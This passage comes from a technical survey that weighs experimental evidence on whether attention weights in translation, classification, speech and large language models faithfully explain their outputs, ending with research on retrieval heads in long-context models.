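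These figures also depend on the number of possible answers. Random guessing would get about half the film reviews right, so even a badly damaged classifier can look fairly accurate. Lucky guesses are less likely on bAbI because it has more possible answers. The question reaches the bAbI classifier only through the weights, so shuffling them also distorts the classifier's information about the question. The study therefore shows that a review classifier can work without sensible-looking weights, but not how much of the difference between the review and bAbI results comes from the task alone.

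### Weights that a model never met in training

The table above has two columns for equal weights, one for models trained with them and one for models given them only in testing. A model trained with equal weights can adapt to them, so its loss in score shows how much learned weights help with the task. Imposing equal weights on a finished model also gives the later parts of the network vectors unlike any in training. On Multi30k, the score falls by 10.4 points with equal weights from the start and by 29.4 with equal weights imposed after training, which leaves a model that hardly translates at all. On IMDB, the losses are 0.8 and 6.3 points. Most of the loss in testing therefore comes from changing the weights without retraining, so a large drop after shuffling them is poor evidence that the task needs learned weights.

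Serrano and Smith tried to limit this problem by rescaling the weights after each removal. Without rescaling, the summed vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training. But rescaling restores only the total of the weights, so the new combination of vectors can still be unlike those in training.

Attention sinks make the problem worse in transformers. In the "great film" example in the first section, the opening marker had a weight of 0.7 but a value vector of almost zero. If shuffling swaps the weights of the marker and "great", the output changes from (0.77, 0.4) to (2.22, 0.9), which is nearly three times as long. The next layer then receives a much larger vector than the head normally produces. A wrong answer after such a change doesn't necessarily mean that the original weights had identified the important words.

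Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers of BERT and found that performance fell substantially on single-label classification as well as on pair tasks. The gap between the two kinds of task was smaller than the one they had found in recurrent models. In a translation transformer, shuffling did the most damage in the first decoder layer and in cross-attention, where it almost stopped information from reaching the decoder. But shuffling several layers of a transformer might disrupt its computation on any task, whether or not the task depends on precise weights.

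A less drastic replacement gave different results for BERT. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) averaged each head's attention weights over many texts and used this average for every input. The weights no longer depended on the words in the text, but they kept the head's usual pattern, such as high weights on neighbouring words or the separator. The researchers kept the language model frozen and trained a small classifier on its hidden states. Replacing all the weights in versions of BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, lowered scores by an average of only 8% in relative terms. Replacing half the heads usually made little or no difference.

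The table shows results for the smaller version of RoBERTa on four tasks. The score is a correlation coefficient for CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and accuracy or F1 for the others.

| Task | Input | Original weights | Average weights | Each token attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | One text | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | One text | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
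| Paraphrase (MRPC) | Two texts | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Inference (MNLI) | Two texts | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The division into single-label and pair tasks doesn't predict these losses well. Inference loses more than sentiment, as one would expect from the recurrent models. But the largest relative loss is on grammaticality, which has one text and two labels, and the smallest is on paraphrase, which has two texts. The comparison is inexact because the tasks are scored on different scales. Also, some of the altered models did little better on paraphrase than always giving the more common answer. The loss on grammaticality still makes sense, because the same words can form a grammatical or ungrammatical sentence depending on how they relate to each other.

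Whether a model still works without its attention weights can depend on what replaces them. On grammaticality, the model keeps about two thirds of its score with average weights, but almost none when each token attends only to itself. Hassid and colleagues also found that models with better original scores lost more, so the average loss of 8% may understate how much stronger models depend on their weights.

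### Training a transformer with fixed attention

Fixing the attention pattern before training avoids giving the network weights it wasn't trained with. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, did this with a small transformer based on the Llama design. In one version, they drew random numbers for mixing the positions in each layer, used the same numbers for every input, and trained the rest of the network with them fixed. These numbers can be negative, so they are not strictly attention weights, but they serve the same purpose of combining vectors from different positions.

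The version with fixed attention classified Yelp reviews slightly better than an ordinary transformer, with 92.6% correct against 90.6%. It did much worse on a lookup task, in which the model receives a list of up to 30 pairs of symbols, followed by the first symbol of one of the pairs, and has to produce the second symbol of that pair. Its accuracy on this task was 11%, compared with 100% for the ordinary model. It was also clearly worse at predicting the next token in ordinary text.

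Here the gap between review classification and lookup appears within a single architecture. The attention weights weren't changed suddenly after training, and no second text depended on them to reach the classifier. The gap is therefore better evidence for an effect of the task than the drop on SNLI. The results still don't divide neatly by kind of task, though. The transformer with fixed attention learned to add ten-digit numbers perfectly, although the answer is a sequence. The digits that determine each part of a sum are always in much the same places, whereas the right place in the lookup task depends on the question, so a fixed attention pattern can't select it.

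In another version, Dong and colleagues froze the query and key matrices at their random starting values but let the attention weights vary with the input. That model reached 97% on the lookup task, apparently because the trained parts of the network learned to produce hidden states that random queries and keys could match. The pattern of weights therefore matters for lookup even when the query and key matrices are untrained.

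These experiments don't show how an ordinary review classifier uses its attention weights. A network that could have learned the task with fixed attention may still have learned to use its weights, and a heat map could then be informative about that network. The lookup result supports the claim that to find information at an unpredictable position, a model needs a mechanism that varies with the input, which in a transformer is usually attention.

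### Translation, one word at a time

A test score for a whole dataset can hide differences between words, so Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, changed the attention weights separately for each word that a German-to-English model produced. They kept the previous words fixed and checked whether the model would still produce the same next word. The model was a recurrent network with a single set of attention weights per step.

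In one example, the model translates "verfügbar" as "accessible" and gives most of its attention weight to "verfügbar". When Moradi and colleagues moved the weight to "alle" ("everyone"), leaving none on "verfügbar", the model still produced "accessible". They ran several such tests on about 139,000 tokens and counted content words, such as nouns and verbs, separately from function words, such as "the" and "of". They also classed punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker as function words.

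| Change to the weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled so that the top weight moves | 33% | 6% |
| All equal | 53% | 11% |
| Top weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three changes above | 68% | 21% |
| All weight on the original top word | 71% | 83% |
| All weights set to zero | 9% | 0% |

For 68% of function words and 21% of content words, at least one change that shifted the focus away from the word that originally had the most attention left the output the same. These are lower limits, because other weights that Moradi and colleagues did not try might also have preserved the output. Function words make up about two thirds of the output, so a heat map could be wrong about the reason for roughly half of all the tokens in a translation.

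This pattern makes sense because the decoder can often predict a function word from the English it has already generated. It still produced the end-of-sentence marker in 94% of cases, so a heat map would be a poor guide to why a translation stopped too early. Some content words are also predictable from the words before them. The decoder still produced "course" in 87% of cases and "bit" in 88%, perhaps because they so often follow "of" and "a little". But it usually can't predict a noun or verb from the preceding phrase, and the weights mattered much more for those words.

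The row for the original top word provides more positive evidence. When the model could use only the source position with the highest weight, it still produced 83% of content words, so the vector at that position, together with the translation so far, was usually enough. That vector may also contain information from neighbouring German words, so the result doesn't quite show that the highlighted word itself was enough.

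These percentages are hard to compare with those for classifiers. A translation model chooses from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, so a small shift in probability can put a synonym in first place. A film classifier has only two labels, and its choice can stay the same despite a large shift. Serrano and Smith had already warned that a changed decision is too crude a measure for tasks with many possible outputs. Comparing content words with function words avoids this problem because both come from the same model and vocabulary.

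### Training a model to depend on its weights

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, measured faithfulness as the share of output tokens that pass a test. A token passes if the model stops producing it under each of three changes to the attention weights: making them equal, setting the largest to zero, and shuffling them. An ordinary German-to-English model scored 76% for content words and 32% for function words, and a Czech-to-English model scored 78% and 33%. In the German-to-English model, numbers scored highest of all parts of speech, at 84%, and punctuation was near the bottom, at 19%.

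Moradi and colleagues then tried to raise the score by training each model further with an additional objective, which penalised the model for giving a high probability to its original word when the attention weights were wrong. For German to English, the scores rose to 89% for content words and 86% for function words. The BLEU score also rose slightly, from 24.9 to 25.2. In one example, the original model translated "es ist alles hier" as "it's all right", while the new one correctly wrote "it's all here". They suggest that the additional training made the model rely less on guesses from earlier English words.

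Making the weights more concentrated did not have this effect. Another version of the training roughly halved their entropy, a measure of spread, but the German-to-English scores hardly changed. A heat map of more concentrated weights can look more convincing without being more faithful.

The improved scores are flawed evidence of faithfulness because the models had trained on the same kinds of change that the test used. They might have learned to avoid their original answer whenever the attention weights were unusual. Training on one kind of change did improve results on the others, which suggests that the models learned something more general. But passing the test shows only that an output word needs approximately the right weights, not that the source word with the highest weight is the main reason for it. When the output is a comma, that source word often won't be the main reason.

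Moradi and colleagues also left transformers for later work, because a transformer's many heads might differ in faithfulness. They expected attention to be less faithful in larger models, since a better language model can predict more words without using the source. Results from older translation models might therefore overstate how faithful attention is in current systems.

### Redistributing attention in language models

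Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, brought the method to models that generate text with self-attention alone. They tested GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters. Instead of replacing the weights, they added a number $\delta$ to the score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before the softmax:

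$$A'(q, j) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B(j)\right)[q,j],$$

where $B(j)$ is $\delta$ for these tokens and zero for all others. This shifts attention gradually while leaving the model free to respond to the text. Some earlier work had suggested that function words help a model to carry information forward, so more attention to them might improve its use of earlier context.

Dangal and Shakya first checked that the change had raised the attention weights on the selected tokens. With the largest $\delta$, the average weight rose by 16% in OPT and 24% in the smaller LLaMA model. The expected benefits mostly did not appear. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA model showed no significant improvement. OPT gained an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but lost 0.3 points at 40 to 90. The larger LLaMA model got worse, although this result comes from only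 two runs.

Another experiment suggests that these tokens can still be useful. Inserting commas between neighbouring content words, where a clause boundary might fall, harmed the predictions of GPT-2 and OPT less than inserting random content words did. Dangal and Shakya attribute the contrast to changes in the hidden states. In their explanation, a new comma adds a position where the model can compute something, while extra attention to an existing comma only makes more use of what is already there. But they put the random words in random places, so position may explain part of the difference between inserting commas and inserting words.

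The paper concludes that average attention weights mostly describe a model's processing and do not drive it. The evidence for such a general conclusion is limited. The paper measures the shift in attention only for tokens five positions back, so the change may have had little effect on attention at the longer distances where the paper reports no benefit. All the models were also small by current standards, and none had been further trained to follow instructions.

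In Dangal and Shakya's lookup experiment, each text contained four similar facts about people with made-up names, and a model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84% of cases, the smaller LLaMA model in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10%. Attention declined fastest with distance in GPT-2 and slowest in OPT, so these results fit the idea that a faster decline leads to worse retrieval, although Dangal and Shakya say they contradict it. A better argument against the idea is that OPT and the LLaMA model became more successful as the distance grew, even though their average attention to distant tokens fell.

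The average covers every head and layer, so it could fall while a few heads still attended strongly to the right name. Adding attention to commas and prepositions doesn't test those heads either, because the answer is a name. The null results are evidence against average attention as a measure of what a model uses, but the weights of particular heads might still show where an answer came from.

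## Comparing attention weights with other measures of input importance

Researchers compare attention weights with other measures of importance, such as saliency or the effect of deleting words, to test whether the words with the highest weights are also the ones that mattered to the output. This differs from replacing the weights, which tests whether the output depends on them. Agreement between the measures is moderate in translation and speech recognition, and appears higher than in the early results for text classifiers. But in the most direct comparison, which used the same large language models for both kinds of task, agreement was not consistently higher for generation than for classification.

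### Word alignment in translation

Word alignment means linking each word of a translation to the source word or words it translates. If "ein Student" is translated as "a student", "a" links to "ein" and "student" to "Student". Researchers can check a translation model's cross-attention against links that people have marked by hand. To get links from the attention weights, they usually average the weights over all heads in a layer and link each output token to the source token with the highest average.

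The alignment error rate compares the links $A$ that a method proposes with two sets of human links. The sure links $S$ are the unambiguous ones, and the possible links $P$ include these as well as looser matches:

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

If a method links both "a" and "student" to "Student", one of its two links is right, and the error rate is 1 − (1 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 50%. A low rate means that the method is good at finding translations, but it doesn't show that the method explains the model's choices.

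Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, asked whether attention that departs from word alignment is an error or desirable. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) took up the question for transformers in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*. They trained a German-to-English model with six layers and four heads per layer, and tested it on 508 hand-aligned sentence pairs. The attention weights had an alignment error rate of 47.7%, compared with 21.0% for GIZA++, an older program that only aligns words.

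In many of the errors, the decoder gave its highest weight to the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop, neither of which could be a translation of the word. In the best layer, such links made up 60.6% of all errors.

### When a wrong alignment is a good explanation

Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that these links are part of how the model works. The value vector of the end-of-sentence token was close to zero in every head. In five training runs from different random starting points, the model always shrank the vector of either the end-of-sentence token or the full stop, but which one varied between runs.

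The decoder adds the output of cross-attention to a hidden state that already contains information about the English words so far. If nearly all the attention weight is on the end of the source sentence, whose vector is almost zero, the decoder adds almost nothing, and its next word depends mainly on the earlier English words rather than on the source.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà added a little random noise separately to the German and English word vectors and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. In "ladies and gentlemen", "gentlemen" depended heavily on the English context, and gradients attributed this to "ladies". In "begin by thanking", "by" depended mainly on "begin". For both words, the decoder had put much of its attention on the final tokens. The first piece of the surname "Burtone", by contrast, depended almost entirely on the German.

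A link from "gentlemen" to a German full stop is wrong as an alignment, but it correctly indicates that the decoder used little information from the German sentence at that step. This fits Moradi and colleagues' finding that a decoder often produces the same function word after large changes to its attention weights.

The detailed evidence comes from one sentence. For the whole test set, Ferrando and Costa-jussà report how often words of each part of speech put more than half of their weight on the final tokens. Prepositions, which the preceding verb often determines, do so 49.1% of the time, and numbers, which are hard to predict, 6.8%. Other figures fit the argument less well. Nouns are at 24%, well above articles (9.4%) and auxiliary verbs (4.5%), although one would expect nouns to need the source more.

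The argument also changes how to read a heat map. A dark square at the full stop doesn't mean that the full stop produced "gentlemen", because the full stop or end token has a value vector near zero. The weights don't show this. Even a reader who knows it can't tell from the map that "ladies" was the important word, which Ferrando and Costa-jussà needed gradients to find.

Setting the weights on the final tokens to zero and using the highest remaining weight lowered the error rate from 47.7% to 39.3%, so the decoder often gave some weight to the right German word as well. This removed only about a sixth of the errors, although 60.6% of them had involved the final tokens. In the other cases, the highest remaining weight was also on a wrong word, or the English word had no direct German counterpart.

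### Alignments from saliency

Ding and colleagues looked for better alignments in trained translation models without changing the models. For each source word, they multiplied the word's vector by the gradient of an output word's probability. Gradients in a transformer can vary erratically between very similar inputs, so they also averaged the result over 30 copies of the sentence with random noise added to the word vectors.

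The table gives their error rates for German to English, in per cent. For the first three columns of results, the models processed a human translation, and errors were measured against hand-made links. For the last two, the models processed their own translations, and automatic alignment tools supplied the links.

| Architecture | Attention | Plain gradient | Smoothed gradient | Attention, own translation | Smoothed gradient, own translation |
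|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 38.5 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 27.4 | 13.7 |
| Recurrent | 42.8 | 47.5 | 31.4 | 33.6 | 20.5 |
| Transformer | 53.4 | 77.7 | 36.4 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

Smoothed gradients did better than attention in every case. Smoothing the attention weights in the same way didn't help, so the improvement came from combining noise with gradients. (Ding and colleagues chose the amount of noise using 30 of the transformer's test sentences, which may flatter that result slightly.)

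The error rate for attention differed greatly between architectures on the same task and data. It was highest for the transformer, whose weights were also more concentrated than the convolutional model's. A clean-looking heat map from the transformer would therefore have been wrong more often.

Part of the transformer's high error rate probably comes from attention to final tokens, which Ferrando and Costa-jussà consider informative. Ding and colleagues computed saliency only for the German words, so their method always picks the most influential German word, even for an English word like "gentlemen" that none of them influenced much. The two studies can be reconciled because attention to the final tokens carries some information about how much the decoder used the source, while saliency helps identify which source word it used.

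Ding and colleagues advise against using word alignment to rank saliency methods, because the right alignment is often ambiguous. They suggest simpler tests with a clear answer, such as whether a method finds the subject that a verb agrees with.

In summarisation, another generation task, attention and saliency can disagree. *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization* (2019) computed saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes an output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. The attention weights changed greatly from one summary word to the next, but the saliency maps for 50 summary words were almost identical. Blocking the part of the score that flowed back through attention hardly changed the maps, so most of the encoder's information seems to have reached the decoder by another route.

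This is a weak counterexample to the idea that attention weights explain generation in general. The saliency method may have been at fault, because its maps didn't highlight "video", a word that seemed important for the summary. Ding and colleagues also doubt that this method is mathematically sound for models with attention.

### Speech recognition and speech translation

Many speech systems use cross-attention to estimate when a speaker said each word. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) tests how well the weights match saliency in three models, each with a separate encoder and decoder. The base model has 125 million parameters and transcribes English. The two larger models, with 474 and 878 million, transcribe English and Italian and translate between them.

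Papi and colleagues measured saliency with SPES, which works on a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy at each time and frequency. SPES groups the grid into patches, blanks each patch with a probability of one half, and records how much the model's probabilities for each output token change. It repeats this 20,000 times. Cross-attention has a weight for each time step but none for individual frequencies, so they reduced the saliency map to the same form by taking the highest value within each step.

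In the base model, the correlation between a single head's attention weights and saliency ranged from −0.02 to 0.52. Averaging the eight heads of the last layer gave a correlation of 0.588, higher than any single head's, presumably because the heads' individual errors partly cancelled out. Correlations in the first two layers were below 0.2.

In the larger models, averaging across all heads and layers gave correlations ranging from 0.49 for Italian-to-English translation to 0.63 for English transcription. Papi and colleagues suggest this is because translation is harder and the models had much less Italian training data. Both are generation tasks, so a single figure for "generation" would hide a considerable difference.

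The weights correlated more strongly (0.52 to 0.75) with saliency for the encoder's output vectors, which cross-attention directly combines. The difference suggests that some of the mismatch arises because the encoder has already mixed information from different moments of the recording.

Papi and colleagues conclude that cross-attention captures about half of the input's relevance, but a quarter is the better figure, because with a correlation of 0.5, a straight-line fit on the attention weights would account for 25% (0.5 squared) of the variance in saliency. By the same calculation, 0.588 corresponds to 35% of the variance, and the highest correlation with encoder outputs, 0.75, to a little over half.

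Even these shares depend on how one prepares the maps. In a preliminary test on the base model's last layer, averaging the saliency values within each time step gave a correlation of 0.466, while taking the highest value gave 0.582. Because transcription follows the order of the recording, any map that moved steadily from left to right would probably correlate with both attention and saliency. Part of the agreement may therefore come from timing alone.

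A deletion test compared the two more directly on the base model. It blanked the highest-ranked parts of the recording in steps of 5% and measured how much the transcription errors increased. A higher score means a better ranking:

| Ranking | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 41.2 |
| Saliency, same resolution as attention | 52.9 |
| Saliency, full resolution in time and frequency | 91.3 |

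Attention is about 12 points worse than saliency at the same resolution. The gap to the full-resolution map is much larger, mainly because attention weights can't show which frequencies matter, however faithful they are. The test may also favour SPES, since both work by blanking parts of the sound. Cross-attention therefore seems to be a usable but rough guide to when the important sounds occurred.

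### Classification with attention on top of an encoder

Jain and Wallace found that attention weights in text classifiers often did not correlate with gradient-based importance. Their models were mostly recurrent. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) compared five encoders, including BERT, on five single-label datasets, with the same kind of attention layer on top of each encoder. The BERT test therefore applies to the added layer, not to the 144 heads inside BERT.

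As Serrano and Smith had done with attention weights, they removed words in order of importance until the predicted label changed. They also tried to improve the rankings by giving every word in the vocabulary a learned score that is the same in every context. The classifier then receives

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i \, s_{x_i} h_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight, $h_i$ the hidden state and $s_{x_i}$ the score of the word at position $i$. The aim was to tie the explanation more closely to individual words.

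The table shows the average percentage of words they had to remove using the simplest version of the scores, where lower is better.

| Encoder | Attention | Attention × gradient | Attention, with word scores | Attention × gradient, with word scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59 | 52 | 46 | 29 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 56 | 44 | 48 | 20 |
| Recurrent (GRU) | 57 | 43 | 45 | 16 |
| Convolutional | 45 | 27 | 47 | 16 |
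| Each word separately | 41 | 17 | 43 | 15 |

Without word scores, attention did worst with BERT and best with the encoder that processes each word separately. Serrano and Smith had found the same pattern with recurrent and simpler encoders. Every row uses the same five classification tasks, so the differences between rows come from the encoder.

The word scores helped much more when Chrysostomou and Aletras multiplied the attention weights by their gradients. This is probably because, in the formula, a word's contribution now depends on both $\alpha_i$ and $s_{x_i}$, and the gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ includes $s_{x_i}$, while the attention weight alone does not. When they removed only the highest-ranked word, the scores made raw attention worse for four of the five encoders.

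Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their best method beat three standard importance measures in 40 of 50 cases. But they tested their method on models modified to include word scores, and the standard measures on models without them. When they applied the standard measures to the modified models, the results usually improved as well. At least part of the gain therefore comes from the modified classifier being easier to explain in general.

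### Words that count against the answer

Because attention weights can't be negative, a highly weighted word may count against the model's answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens by removing the input with the highest weight and checking whether the model became more confident in its original answer. If it did, the input had counted against that answer, and a heat map that presented it as the reason would be misleading.

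One example is a restaurant review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classifies it as negative, so "good" counts against that classification, but its attention weight is positive like every other word's.

| Importance measure | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × size of gradient only | 15% | 7% | 25% |
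| Attention × sign of gradient only | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

In 28% to 40% of cases, the input with the highest attention weight counted against the answer. Some of these cases may be unimportant, because the test treats a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one. This is still a serious weakness of attention weights, because in a binary decision the reader mainly wants to know which words supported each side. Using the gradient together with the attention weights nearly eliminated the problem.

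Attention did worst on questions about images, a pair task whose two inputs are a picture and a question. This is the opposite of what the task argument predicts, but the comparison isn't fair because Liu and colleagues used transformers only for images, and recurrent and convolutional models for the text tasks. They also found that adding layers to the text models increased the number of failures.

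The problem also occurs in translation. In one of Ding and colleagues' translations, the German word "nur" ("only") made the English word "should" less likely. A saliency method that ignored the sign of the effect linked the two words, while their own method gave "nur" a large negative score. Attention weights in a translation model can't distinguish words that make an output more likely from words that make it less likely either.

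### The same language models on classification and generation

These studies change the architecture or the test along with the task. Few researchers have applied the same faithfulness test to the same transformer on both classification and generation. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) does so with the instruction-following, decoder-only models Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion).

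They built on a test from *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024). That test keeps each input token with a probability equal to its importance score, blanks the others, and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. If the scores are good, keeping the important tokens should change these probabilities little. A second version removes the important tokens instead, which should change the probabilities a lot.

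The original test has a flaw. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text and so does better. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and attention kept 17, and the random scores came out well ahead (0.132 against 0.052). Huang and Chan fix this by raising each method's scores to a power $\gamma$, which they choose so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

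$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\gamma} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.64 and 0.04 become 0.8 and 0.2 when $\gamma$ is one half, which raises their average from 0.34 to 0.5. Every method then keeps the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan repeated the test for targets from 5% to 95% and combined the results.

The sizes of the scores aren't comparable across tasks, partly because the classification score concerns a single label token and the generation score is an average over many tokens. Ranks are safer to compare, so the table shows where last-layer attention ranked among the methods tested. There were nine methods for the smaller models and eight for the large one, counting random scores as a method.

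| Dataset | Task | Keeping, two smaller models | Keeping, 70B model | Removing, two smaller models | Removing, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Review sentiment | 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 and 4 | 1 |
| SST-2 | Sentence sentiment | 2 and 2 | 2 | 8 and 8 | 1 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no question on a passage | 4 and 7 | 6 | 7 and 8 | 6 |
| TellMeWhy | Answering why-questions on a story | 6 and 6 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
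| WikiBio | Writing a biography | 6 and 7 | 1 | 3 and 3 | 2 |

For the two smaller models, whether attention does better on generation or sentiment depends on the test. When the test keeps the important tokens, attention ranks near the top among the measures on sentiment and in the lower half on generation, contrary to the claim that attention is safer to use for generation. When the test removes those tokens, attention does consistently well on generation but poorly on SST-2, which fits the claim. In the 70-billion-parameter model, attention does well on both kinds of task.

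BoolQ is the only pair task, and attention usually ranks in the lower half there. The question and the passage form one sequence, as they do in BERT, so there is little reason to expect attention to do better on pair tasks.

These ranks are only rough evidence. On SST-2, random scores beat most of the real methods in the removal test for both smaller models, so the test can't separate good methods from bad ones well there. Differences between neighbouring ranks are often tiny. The study also covers only the last layer, and attention might do better or worse in another layer or in a few selected heads.

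Huang and Chan also ran a version that removed tokens but kept the model's original attention weights, so the model could not redirect its attention to the remaining tokens. In this version, several other methods consistently did better than raw attention, which suggests that some heavily weighted tokens had little effect on the output.

*Noiser* (2025), another recent comparison, is much less favourable to attention. It tested six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on text generation. On LongRA, last-layer attention had an average faithfulness score of 0.47, compared with 2.40 for gradient × input and 3.01 for occlusion, which blanks parts of the input and measures the effect. Attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers, was no better at 0.48. For several methods, the published LongRA results for two of the models are identical to four decimal places, probably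 because of a copying error, but the gap remains large without those models.

LongRA is a task in which one word earlier in the text largely determines the next word. In an example from Zhao and Shan, a model should produce "Nashville" because the text mentions "Tennessee", but attention gave "Tennessee" too little importance. The task is similar to looking something up in the text, so one might expect attention to do well on it.

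On WikiBio, *Noiser* again found attention far behind gradient × input (0.26 against 2.04), while Huang and Chan ranked attention first or second in their largest model. The task is the same and all the models generate text in the same way, so the choice of model and test can apparently matter more than whether the task is classification or generation.

### Why not use saliency directly?

Bastings and Filippova object to this whole line of research. They argue that researchers who judge attention by how well it agrees with saliency must already trust saliency more, so they could use saliency instead. Saliency also directly answers the developer's question of which inputs mattered most to the output.

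One reply is that attention is cheaper. A model computes its attention weights anyway, while saliency needs extra work. Bastings and Filippova answer that a gradient takes only one additional pass backwards through the network. Huang and Chan's timings for Llama on IMDB reviews support them:

| Method | Seconds per review |
|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients (averages gradients between a blank input and the real one) | 6.45 |
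| Value zeroing (blanks each token's value vector in turn) | 45.20 |

The argument that attention weights take less computing time is stronger when the alternative is a method that repeatedly changes the input. Papi and colleagues needed a few minutes on one graphics processor to run their speech models and extract the attention weights. Computing the saliency maps took about 27 hours for the base model and six to eight days for the largest. A live transcription service couldn't compute such maps as it runs, and attention may be a good enough rough guide for timing subtitles.

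The other reply is that saliency methods disagree with each other. In Ding and colleagues' transformer, word alignments from plain gradients had an error rate of 77.7% and those from smoothed gradients 36.4%, with attention in between. Chrysostomou and Aletras found a similar spread for BERT on IMDB reviews. In one version of the model, they had to remove 23% of the words to change the label when they ranked words by the effect of leaving each one out, 43% when they used integrated gradients, and 69% when they used gradient × input. Bastings and Filippova accept that some saliency methods are unreliable, and that a list of word scores can explain a complex model only in a narrow sense.

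Because of this disagreement, a low correlation with one saliency method is weak evidence that attention weights are unfaithful, and a high correlation with a poor method is little evidence that they are faithful. The disagreement doesn't make attention weights more faithful, but it weakens the case for replacing them with whichever saliency method is easiest to compute, since a plain gradient can be worse. A developer who is unsure about a particular word can delete it and run the model again, which takes about as long as producing the heat map.

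## Retrieval heads: finding them and switching them off

When a language model copies a fact from a long document, a small share of its attention heads put their highest weight on the token the model is about to write. Switching these heads off usually makes the model fail to find the fact, while switching off the same number of random heads does much less harm. An average over all heads, like Dangal and Shakya's, can easily miss these heads. If 50 heads out of 1,000 give the answer a weight of 0.8 and the rest give it almost nothing, the average weight is only about 0.04.

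### The needle test and the retrieval score

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues found these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt had published in 2023. In this test, a model has to answer a question from one sentence (the needle) hidden in a long, unrelated text. In one needle, the top recommendation for a visitor to San Francisco is a sandwich in Dolores Park. The researchers checked by hand that the model could not answer from knowledge stored in its weights, so a correct answer must have come from the needle.

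As the model wrote its answer, Wu and colleagues examined every head at every step. By their definition, a head copies a token if the token that the model is writing occurs in the needle and the head's highest weight falls on that same token there. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

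In the paper's example, the needle has 10 tokens and the head copies 9 of them, so the head scores 0.9. Only the position of the highest weight counts. A head gets full credit for giving the right token a weight of 0.3 if every other token gets less, but no credit for giving it 0.45 if the attention sink at the start of the text gets 0.5.

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model, combining three needles with 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and 10 positions in the text. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. In models from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5), only 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Some retrieval heads were active whatever the needle was about. In a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test. Others copied only certain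 parts of a needle, such as the words about the sandwich.

After further training, mostly the same heads did the retrieval. Retrieval scores in a base model correlated above 0.8 with those in versions derived from it, for example by training on longer texts or on conversations. Between model families the correlations were below 0.1, but this means little, because heads are numbered arbitrarily and there is no reason to expect the fifth head of one model to resemble the fifth head of another.

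### Switching the heads off

A retrieval score describes where a head attends, and a head could attend to the answer without affecting what the model writes. Wu and colleagues therefore masked heads in order of their scores and tested the models on needles that had not been used to find the heads. With the top 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model's score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads had a much smaller effect.

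The models failed gradually. Once the heads with scores above about 0.4 were masked, a model would typically retrieve only part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park. With more heads masked, it made up fluent answers, such as a recommendation to visit the Golden Gate Bridge.

The models sometimes failed even without masking, and the retrieval heads' weights differed with the type of error. When a model invented an answer, these heads mostly attended to the first token of the text, a typical attention sink. When it copied the wrong sentence, they attended to that sentence. In this test, the weights of a few selected heads can therefore help show whether an answer came from the document and from which part.

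The same heads seem to work at very different input lengths. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) used inputs of about 8,000 tokens to locate them in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images. On inputs of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens, masking these heads cut accuracy to 9.1% when the needle was text and to zero when it was an image.

### Lookup and memory within one model

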